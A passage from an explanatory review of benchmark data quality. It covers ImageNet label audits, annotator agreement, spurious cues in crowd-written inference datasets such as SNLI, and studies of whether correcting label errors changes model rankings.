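Some of ImageNet's categories also had no clear boundaries, even for experts. The specialists judged 11.5% of the wildlife categories unclear and found that 11.9% overlapped with others. For instance, ImageNet has separate categories for meerkats and mongooses, although a meerkat is a mongoose. The competition's organisers had claimed that no categories overlapped, but they had checked only that none stood above another in WordNet's hierarchy. One specialist wrote at length about whether a katydid counts as a cricket, which depends on how broadly one uses the word "cricket". The specialists' agreement averaged 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected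 measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two annotators. Their labels are still far more credible than those a crowd accepted almost unanimously, because the specialists knew how to identify the wildlife.

### Audits from 2022 to 2026

Expert review sometimes raises a model's score. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined 676 apparent mistakes by a single model on 20,000 validation images for which an earlier panel had recorded extra valid labels. They concluded that about 44% weren't clear mistakes, because the model was right, the case was unclear, or the recorded label was wrong. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were serious, such as taking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. They reviewed only apparent mistakes, not cases where the model might have matched a wrong label, so their corrections could only raise its score.

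The five panel members discussed every new prediction on which they disagreed. Quite often, one of them had noticed evidence that the other four had missed, and this changed the result. A simple vote would have ignored that evidence. In one case, the panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and confirmed from pictures of that city's taxis that a plain yellow car was a taxi.

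In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel the images in 625 categories. The researchers left out most wildlife that only a specialist could identify, but still found the original label wrong or inapplicable for about 14% of images, so ignorance of animals is only part of the explanation. They also checked their own labels by re-examining difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with them. Annotators, who could not see where each answer came from, adopted or added the model's answer in about half of these cases.

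The most thorough audit so far covers all 50,000 validation images. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators, gave them groups of related categories to study, and asked them to label every object that a viewer would notice immediately. The annotators could consult models' suggestions and a wildlife website with expert-verified identifications.

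| What the new labels show | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One label, the same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One label, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several labels, not including the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Nothing from the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to the 12% of labels that Volkov and colleagues count as wrong. The 30.6% in the second row are correct but incomplete. The share of images that need several labels depends heavily on the instructions, and earlier audits put it between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but gave this up because the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked.

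Language models that can process images gained five or six points of accuracy under the new labels, while most models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained about one point or less. This suggests that the trained models had learned some patterns specific to the old labels. Even so, EVA-02 ranked first under both sets of labels.

Volkov and colleagues had expected clear guidelines and trained annotators to be enough, but they had to revise the definitions several times during the work because new problems kept appearing, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. They also acknowledge that all the annotators follow one shared table of definitions, so if a definition is wrong, every label that depends on it will be wrong too. Agreement can't reveal such errors, because the shared table keeps the labels consistent. The annotators were all Europeans without expert knowledge of wildlife, and the models'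 suggestions may have influenced them. The 12% is a better estimate than 0.3%, but it isn't final.

### Research groups that agreed on different things

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes the usual view that high agreement indicates clear instructions and straightforward data. Labels can still be wrong when both are present. ImageNet's instructions were clear, and a picture of a ferret seems straightforward to anyone who doesn't know that there are several kinds of ferret.

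In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when researchers try to raise agreement. They had six pairs of researchers rate chatbots' replies on five-point scales for how appropriate, informative and humanlike they were. Every pair received the same one-sentence definitions and wrote its own detailed guidelines. The partners rated 50 replies separately, compared their ratings for half an hour, and then rated replies again.

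Groups 1 and 2 had to keep rating the same 50 replies, in a different order each time, until their average kappa reached 0.7. They then did the same with new replies. Both groups succeeded, but on all three scales raters agreed more with members of their own group than with members of the other. The gap was smallest for appropriateness, which both groups took to mean that the reply made sense in context.

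The guidelines explain the gap on the other scales. Group 1 judged information by how specific a reply was, while Group 2 judged it by length and factual accuracy. A long, accurate but vague reply would presumably score well with Group 2 and badly with Group 1. Either group could have published its ratings as a measure of "information content" with a respectable kappa, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that another group's ratings under the same name measured something else.

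The other four groups moved on to new replies after each discussion even if they had missed the target, and none of them reached it. They also used different criteria. Groups 3 and 6 judged how humanlike a reply was without considering the message it answered, so a reply that merely repeated that message could score highly, whereas groups 4 and 5 marked such replies down.

Lee and colleagues then gave each group's guidelines to crowdworkers who had passed a trial. The table gives the workers' agreement as kappa.

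| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using Group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using Group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using Group 1's, one using Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average for Groups 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for Groups 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

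Workers with the same guidelines usually agreed more than workers with different ones, but not always. On information, workers using Group 1's guidelines agreed less with one another than with workers using Group 2's. Most of the workers' agreement figures are also very low, so the researchers' agreement depended partly on understandings they had not written into the guidelines.

The experiment supports the claim that high agreement within a group doesn't determine what its labels mean. It is weaker evidence for the stronger claim that pursuing agreement increases disagreement between groups. To show that, Lee and colleagues would need to compare agreement between groups before and after the groups wrote their guidelines, but they report only the agreement afterward. The researchers also all co-wrote the paper, and only two groups reached the target.

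Lee and colleagues cite a study in which crowdworkers and experts rated machine-written summaries. The crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with one another, and the experts agreed well with one another, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. At least one group must have been rating something other than the intended quality, even though its members agreed.

### When agreement is useful evidence

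Agreement is good evidence that a label is right when the annotators are unlikely to make the same mistake. Thomas and colleagues point out that when people with different professional backgrounds agree on a difficult judgement, the example is probably unusually clear. Agreement is weaker evidence when the annotators trained together or spent an afternoon negotiating a common rule. Thomas and colleagues criticise papers that report only that annotators discussed their differences until kappa was high enough. Vasudevan's panel also discussed its differences, but its members were looking for evidence about the image and had no target to reach.

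Volkov and colleagues relied on agreement themselves when they looked for errors in other datasets derived from ImageNet. They used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. Measured against the new ImageNet labels, the models were right about 78% and 89% of the time individually, and about 95% of the time when they agreed. Part of the improvement arises because the models agree mostly on easy images, but their agreement still helps a team identify which labels it can trust.

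Low agreement is often more informative than high agreement. For some ImageNet categories, workers did not reach a majority on any image, and Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that those categories were hard to illustrate. A team with this result knows it must change the question, the category or the annotators, though it doesn't yet know which.

Agreement is also a good sign that labels are right when annotators have the information they need. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes a dataset of scientific citations, labelled by whether and how they misrepresent the cited paper. Two annotators labelled small samples from the dataset's two parts. An expert then reviewed the labels on which they agreed, and confirmed 83.3% in one part and 100% in the other. The paper concludes that agreed labels are "almost always correct", which somewhat overstates the result for the first part,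 where the sample contained only 15 citations. Still, having an expert check a sample of agreed labels is the right method, and it takes little work. Many teams ask an expert to review only the items on which annotators disagree, which would probably have left ImageNet's ferret labels unchanged.

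## Do crowd-written text datasets test the intended skill?

In many text benchmarks, crowdworkers write the examples as well as label them, whereas ImageNet's workers judged existing photographs. Even if nearly every label in such a text dataset is right, a model can score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to test, because the wording of the examples can reveal the answers.

### How crowdworkers wrote SNLI

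SNLI is a benchmark for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), aiming to make it large enough to train neural networks. It has 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as any comparable dataset had at the time.

About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk read captions of photographs, without seeing the photographs. For each caption, called the premise, a worker wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses. The instructions included an example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

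| Label | What the worker had to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A caption that is definitely true | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral | A caption that might be true | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction | A caption that is definitely false | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

Each sentence came with a label, because the worker had written it to fit one. Bowman and colleagues then had about a tenth of the pairs checked, including the whole test set. Four more workers labelled each of these pairs, giving it five labels including the writer's. At least three of the five labels matched on 98% of these pairs, and all five matched on 58%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.70, which is conventionally called "substantial". Some of the remaining disagreement is probably the persistent kind that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski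 later found in inference data. Bowman and colleagues called the agreement "extremely high" and took it as a sign that the dataset was good enough to pose a realistic task.

### Guessing the label from half the example

A hypothesis on its own shouldn't reveal its label. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts one caption and could follow from another. Two groups tested this by training models on the hypotheses alone. A model that always gives SNLI's most common label is right 34.3% of the time. A simple classifier that used only words and pairs of words reached 67.0% in Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues' *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). A neural network reached 69.0% in Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues' *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018).

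The models had learned spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in a dataset but are not part of the task. A worker with three sentences to write needs a quick method for each, and an easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there or that everyone is asleep. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) analysed part of SNLI in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* and found that 93% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 84% of those containing "sleeping".

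Gururangan and colleagues found similar habits for the other labels. Workers produced entailments by replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". They produced neutral sentences by adding a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", so these sentences tended to be longer. No single cue word is very common, so a classifier needs many of them. Some cue words probably came from the instructions, whose example of an entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors".

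Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets, five of which appear below.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Accuracy without the premise | Accuracy of the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Existing sentences altered by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |
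| SPR | Templates filled from an earlier dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |

The cues helped most in SNLI and in MultiNLI, a later dataset that draws its premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. But they also helped a good deal in SPR, where crowdworkers wrote none of the text, so such cues can arise without crowd-writing.

These results show that a model could rely on cues, but they don't show whether models given both sentences do. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, so its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it handled inference. Still, 72.7% is far above chance on examples where the cues often point to the wrong answer, so the model must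 have learned something about how the two sentences relate.

### Why the validators agreed anyway

The workers who checked SNLI saw pairs in batches of five and chose one label for each pair. A careful reader would correctly say that "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts "Two dogs are running through a field". The problem is how often certain words appear with certain labels across the dataset. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, these cues don't make any individual example incorrect.

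Suppose a dataset has 300 premise-hypothesis pairs, 100 for each label, and every label is right. The word "sleeping" appears in 25 hypotheses, 21 of which are contradictions. Five careful validators will agree on all 300 pairs, giving a kappa of 1. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" will be right on 21 of the 25 pairs without reading a premise. Rewriting the hypotheses so that "sleeping" was equally common under all three labels would remove this cue, but kappa would still be 1.

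The same habits may even raise agreement, since a blunt contradiction is easy to recognise. In SNLI, kappa was 0.77 for contradictions and 0.60 for neutral sentences, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A hypothesis-only model is a much better check, and it needs no further labels.

### Learning the writer instead of the task

A few workers often write most of a dataset, and each has their own writing habits. If one worker tends to make the correct option longer than the wrong ones, a model can learn to recognise that worker's style and pick the longest option. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for this kind of effect in MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

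"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" first trained BERT to tell which of a dataset's five most productive workers, if any, had written an example. BERT did this well for CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, and poorly for MultiNLI, with scores below 0.5. The paper then tested BERT on examples by workers who were absent from its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of new workers than on random test sets of the same size. Results for the other two datasets were mixed, with drops of up to 10 points in CommonsenseQA and 5 in MultiNLI, and gains for some groups. The OpenBookQA drop was consistent in direction, but its size is uncertain because each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions.

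The new workers might simply have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most productive workers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each worker's examples into the training set, keeping its size the same. Accuracy on the rest of that worker's examples rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets. A few examples shouldn't help so much if the questions are merely hard, so the model had probably done worse before because it hadn't seen the worker's style. The change was marginal in MultiNLI, which has over 400,000 examples by 380 writers, none of whom wrote more than about a tenth of it.

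Other patterns come from the people who design the task. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the example questions in the instructions for 14 benchmarks with what workers wrote. The most frequent word pattern in each set of instructions appeared, on average, in about 73% of the instructions' examples and 61% of the collected data. For Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun or name refers to, 36% of the instructions' examples began "What is the name", as did about 59% of the questions workers wrote.

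Several benchmarks count as patterned because many of their questions begin with "What is" or something similar. People normally ask questions this way, so these patterns are weak evidence that the examples in the instructions influenced workers. The evidence is stronger for Quoref and one other benchmark, where workers who received instructions without examples used the dominant pattern much less.

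Parmar and colleagues also measured how instruction patterns affect model scores. They trained a smaller and a larger version of the same language model on all the data, then tested both on six benchmarks. The smaller one scored about 5 points lower on average on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, and the larger one about 1.5 points lower. When they trained only on patterned questions, the gaps grew to about 9 and 4 points. Instruction patterns clearly narrow what a benchmark covers, but they distort the scores of stronger models less.

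### Benchmarks for stereotypes

If a team hasn't defined the concept its benchmark tests, the workers who write the examples decide what it means. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks meant to measure whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Crowdworkers wrote most of the content of two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Each test in these two compares a stereotypical sentence with a contrasting one, and an unbiased model should prefer the stereotypical sentence in half of the tests.

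The title of "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" refers to a StereoSet test of racial stereotypes. The model reads a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon, then chooses between an exchange student who excels at art and drama and one who excels at football. Norwegians are not a race, and neither continuation is related to the first sentence. Another test contrasts a caring mother with a mean one. This can't show whether a model holds the harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because that would require comparing mothers with fathers. In a CrowS-Pairs test, the model chooses between "poor" and "rich" to explain why Vince had very little money. Any competent model will prefer "poor", because "rich" contradicts the rest of the sentence.

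Blodgett and colleagues checked a sample of about 100 tests from each part of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Who wrote it | Tests with no problems | Tests with no problems or only basic ones, such as typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | Mostly crowdworkers | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, pairs of sentences | Mostly crowdworkers | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Crowdworkers | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, tests that need world knowledge | Researchers | 22% | 28% |
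| WinoBias, tests that grammar can settle | Researchers | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | Researchers | 58% | 59% |

About nine in ten of the crowd-written tests had a problem more serious than a typo. The percentages depend on the judgment of four of the paper's authors, and a less strict reader would pass more tests. The comparison with researcher-written tests isn't quite fair, because WinoBias and Winogender test only whether models link jobs to genders. Blodgett and colleagues also see an advantage in crowdsourcing, since workers may think of stereotypes and phrasings that researchers would miss. They suggest involving experts, including people who have been harmed by stereotyping, when deciding what to include.

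### Writing examples that fool a model

One response to spurious cues is to have workers write examples that defeat a model that exploits them. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a passage, a label and access to a model. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, saw the model's answer, and tried again until the model got it wrong or the attempts ran out. Other workers then checked the examples the model got wrong. The researchers ran three rounds, training a stronger model on the new data after each one. Each checked example that the model got wrong took nearly five minutes to produce on average.

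The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on the test set from each round. Guessing would score 33%.

| What the model sees | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | Old and new datasets | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Hypothesis only | Old and new datasets | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Hypothesis only | SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

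The bottom row shows that cues learned from SNLI and MultiNLI did not help on the new tests, so the method succeeded against the cues it targeted. The middle row shows that the new data has cues of its own. Nie and colleagues describe hypothesis-only models as performing poorly here, but these models scored 43% to 50%, which is well above chance. In the last two rounds, giving models the premise as well added less than three points. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gain to the difficulty of the tests, since RoBERTa did well on MultiNLI after training only on their new data.

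Nie and colleagues also followed the advice to test on new annotators, reserving some workers' examples for the test set. Three models trained on the new data scored between 3 and 5 points lower on those workers' examples than on the whole test set, a difference Nie and colleagues call negligible. Two of these models, when trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored about the same on both, so the reserved examples don't seem to be harder in themselves. Familiarity with the other workers' style probably accounts for some of the gap, which is still much smaller than the one Geva and colleagues found for OpenBookQA.

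### Filtering out predictable examples

Removing the giveaway examples afterwards is cheaper than collecting new ones, but Gururangan and colleagues doubted that it would be simple. If a team deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word will then appear only in entailment and neutral examples and become a cue for those labels. They preferred to balance cues across labels. Teams also have to know what to look for. *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2022) compiled 68 properties of text that might reveal or produce such biases.

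AFLite, a filtering method introduced with the *WinoGrande* (2019) dataset of commonsense problems, finds and removes predictable examples. A language model first turns each example into a list of numbers. The method then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and records how often they correctly label each example they weren't trained on. It deletes the most predictable examples and repeats the process on the rest. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI.

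| Version of SNLI | Training pairs | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 550,000 | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| Random sample | 92,000 | 88.3% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| Filtered with a weaker model | 138,000 | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

Filtering with RoBERTa removed much of what a model could guess from the hypothesis alone, though the model's accuracy of 48.5% was still above chance. Comparison with the random sample shows that the smaller training set explains little of the drop. Models trained on a larger filtered version did better on one set of tests designed to catch reliance on overlapping words, but about the same as before on most others.

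Human accuracy also fell after filtering. Individual annotators differed from the recorded label about 12% of the time in the original data and 22% in the filtered data. Le Bras and colleagues suspect that the filter removed some examples that were legitimately easy. The filter probably also left a higher share of disputed or mislabelled pairs, because disputed labels are hard for a classifier to predict. A low score on the filtered set therefore partly reflects disputed or incorrect labels.

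Teams can instead keep all the examples and change the training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. In that work, "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the strongest signs of a contradiction in SNLI. Leaving out the reweighting lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points, but this can't show whether the method works, because models can use the same cues to score well on SNLI's test set.

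### Examples written by language models

Language models are now a cheap substitute for crowdworkers, but their sentences contain the same clues to the label more often. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses then labelled 86% of Mistral's correctly, 91% of Llama 2's and 96% of GPT-4's, compared with 72% of those in the original SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A classifier trained on the human sentences did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on other human ones.

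GPT-4's labels were still good. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. A team that compared the datasets only by label accuracy would have chosen GPT-4's, which had the stronger cues.

### Hidden questions in 2025 and 2026

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models which reason before answering also do surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions when they see only the answer options. Their written reasoning shows that they sometimes use a shallow shortcut and sometimes work out the missing question. Working out the question is a real skill, so success on part of an example doesn't always mean the benchmark is flawed.

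Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested 11,990 questions with official answers from Ukraine's examinations for judges. With the question hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right one of four options 38.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku could often answer this way, and Haiku's score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20.4%. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right with the question hidden. A preference for certain positions, such as always choosing A, didn't explain this. Of 18 models not used in the filtering, four scored well above chance after a correction for such preferences.

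Le Bras and colleagues found that filtering with a weaker model still hampered a stronger one, but their filter deleted three-quarters of the training pairs, whereas Ovcharov deleted about a third of the questions. Stronger models also know more. One question asks what a child under 14 may do alone, and the options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Ukraine's civil code uses only the first phrase. A model that recognises the phrase knows some law, but hasn't shown that it can apply the law to the question.

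The same test found no such leak in LEXam, another legal benchmark. LEXam's options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the question.

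## Do label errors change which model ranks first?

Correcting a test set's labels changes almost every model's score but usually changes few ranks. In image classification, where researchers have studied the question most, models have largely kept their order when tested on new images, corrected labels or even a new set of categories. Most rank changes have been between models whose scores were already close, or between models that had learned a dataset's labelling errors to different degrees.

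### New images for an old test

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet validation images for years, and might have been tuning the models to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set to find out. They collected photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, from about the same period as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers much the same task as before. At least ten workers judged each photograph. They also mixed original validation images into the task to see how often workers accepted them, then chose ten new images per category with a similar acceptance rate. Finally, the researchers removed any wrong images they noticed themselves.

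Most models scored between 10 and 13 points lower on the 10,000 new images, but their ranking barely changed. The table shows six of the more than 60 models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Original rank | New accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 1 | 72.2% | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 4 | 72.2% | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 21 | 67.0% | 21 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 23 | 66.1% | 24 |
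| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 43 | 61.9% | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 64 | 44.0% | 64 |

NASNet replaced PNASNet in first place on the new test set. But PNASNet had led by only 0.4 points on the original, and the margin of error on the new set was about 0.9 points either way, so the new results can't show which of the two is better.

Accuracy on the new images was about 1.11 times accuracy on the original ones, minus 20.2 points, and this line fit the results well. Models that scored 70% and 80% on the original images would therefore score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones. The choice of images affected scores much more than it affected the models' ranking. When the researchers used the images that workers accepted most often, models scored an average of 2.1 points higher than on the original test, instead of 11.8 points lower, and the results still fell close to a line.

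Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce this pattern. Suppose each classifier has a single skill level s, and the difficulty of a test set's images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a number into the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5 score about 76% and 64%. If the images become harder, so that μ = 0.5, they score 64% and 50%. Harder images lower both scores, but the more skilled classifier always stays ahead. The researchers don't claim that this is the true explanation. It does suggest how an order could change, which is if models differ in something besides general skill, such as how many of the dataset's labelling errors they have learned.

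The experiment tests the effect of new images more directly than the effect of label errors, because repeating the original labelling process probably repeated its systematic errors. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images have wrong labels. If the old and new test sets contain the same kinds of label error, a model that makes those errors could rank too high on both.

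### Finding errors in ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used an algorithm to pick out suspicious ones.

1. A model that has not trained on the examples in question gives each one a probability for every class.
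2. For each class, the algorithm averages the model's confidence in that class over the examples that carry its label. An image labelled "tiger" counts as a probable cheetah if the model's confidence in "cheetah" reaches the cheetah average.
3. These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The algorithm flags that many examples, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another label to the recorded one.
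4. Five Mechanical Turk workers look at each flagged example, or at a random sample in the two largest datasets. They choose the recorded label, the model's label, both or neither. The example counts as an error unless at least three choose the recorded label.

On average, workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples as errors. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. In ImageNet's validation set, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images, and workers confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the whole set.

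These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only the images that the algorithm flagged. Experts who checked a random sample of the unflagged ImageNet images judged 16% wrong, which led Northcutt and colleagues to put the total closer to 20%. That total overstates how many labels are wrong in the ordinary sense, because it includes images that both labels fit. Without those images, the experts' results imply that about 9% of the labels are wrong, nearer to the 12% that Volkov's team later found.

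### What happened to the order of 34 models

Removing the label errors left the overall order of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The order changed greatly only when Northcutt and colleagues tested the models on mislabelled images alone. They scored each model against both the recorded and the corrected labels of the 1,428 images for which at least three workers had agreed on a different label. The table shows some of the results, including two versions of one network from different software libraries.

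| Model | Matches recorded label | Rank | Matches corrected label | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

The leading models fell a long way, and ResNet-18, a fairly small network, rose from last to first. But the rank correlation between the two orders is only about −0.13, where −1 would mean a complete reversal. It is this far from −1 partly because AlexNet and two other weak models stayed near the bottom. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.45.

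NASNet matched the corrected labels 16.1 percentage points less often than ResNet-18 did and matched the wrong recorded labels 13.1 points more often, so most of its deficit came from repeating the recorded errors. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the labelling mistakes in their training data, and that researchers may have favoured designs that happened to do well on the flawed test labels. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

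The method may exaggerate the effect. A ResNet-50 model proposed the corrected labels, so models that make similar guesses had an advantage. The workers who approved those labels were not experts. They accepted the proposed correction for 24.7% of the flagged images, while experts accepted it for 17.7% of the same images. The corrected labels may therefore have counted some of NASNet's correct answers as errors, for instance where it recognised a breed that the workers didn't know.

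### How common errors must be before the order flips

Northcutt and colleagues then asked how common such images would have to be for the smaller models to score higher overall. They excluded the errors for which workers had not agreed on a correction, so the 1,428 corrected images made up 2.9% of the remaining test set. They raised that share by removing correctly labelled images at random, and scored the models against the corrected labels throughout. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when the share reached about 9%.

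The calculation behind this is simple. Let g be the larger model's lead on the correctly labelled images, d the smaller model's lead on the others, and p the share of those others in the test set. The two models tie when

p × d = (1 − p) × g, or p = g / (g + d)

ResNet-18 led one version of ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images and the other by 15.6. For the order to flip when 9% of the images are mislabelled, ResNet-50 must have led by only about 0.9 or 1.5 points on the remaining images, so the two models were nearly tied to begin with. If ResNet-50 had led by six points on those images, which is closer to the usual difference between these networks, and trailed by 8.7 on the mislabelled ones, the order would have flipped at about 41%.

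A second example, from CIFAR-10, is weaker still. VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 when the share of mislabelled images rises by five points, but that estimate comes from just 18 corrected images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a programming benchmark, cites these results as evidence that label errors change rankings only in special circumstances. This is a fair reading of the experiment, although the top models on a mature benchmark are often nearly tied. The calculation also assumes that the extra errors in a noisier dataset would resemble those already found in ImageNet.

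### The same order on a dataset nobody checked

For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) replaced ImageNet's categories as well as its images. They chose 1,000 new categories, such as "cleats" and "batter", and found 1,000 images for each in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. They selected images automatically, by how closely the captions matched a dictionary definition of the category. No person checked the labels, which are far noisier than ImageNet's.

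The researchers compared nine network designs, ranging from AlexNet to designs from the early 2020s. They trained each one from scratch on these images and tested it on other images from the same dataset. They already knew which order would support their argument, and could have been tempted to keep adjusting a network until it ranked where they wanted. To prevent this, they set rules for the adjustments in advance and gave every design the same budget.

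All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best design was roughly 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. The designs' improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

This is good evidence against one of Northcutt's explanations. If researchers had chosen designs mainly for their fit to ImageNet's particular errors, those designs should have lost their advantage on a dataset with different errors. The result doesn't rule out the other explanation. The designs were scored against each dataset's own flawed labels, so a design that is good at learning labelling errors of any kind could have an advantage on both datasets.

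The nine designs were also milestones, most of them clearly better than earlier ones, so their order is easier to preserve than that of close competitors. Salaudeen and Hardt mention an earlier study in which rankings didn't carry over cleanly to several small, older datasets. The noise also harmed the networks in a way that the rankings don't show. When the researchers reused the trained networks for CIFAR-10 and retrained only the last layer, those trained on ImageNet did notably better than those trained on ImageNot.

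### Corrected labels and newer models

In 2020, *Are we done with ImageNet?* found that original accuracy predicted corrected accuracy well among the weaker half of its models, but less well among the best. ImageNet's validation set was fully relabelled in 2026. The table gives Volkov and colleagues' results for eight models, excluding images that show nothing from ImageNet's categories. "Supervised" models learned from ImageNet's own labels, and "captions" models learned to match images with text from the web.

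| Model | Type | Accuracy, original labels | Rank | Accuracy, new labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 1 | 91.4% | 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8% | 2 | 90.5% | 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1% | 3 | 88.2% | 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | Captions | 86.7% | 4 | 89.0% | 3 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.5% | 5 | 87.7% | 7 |
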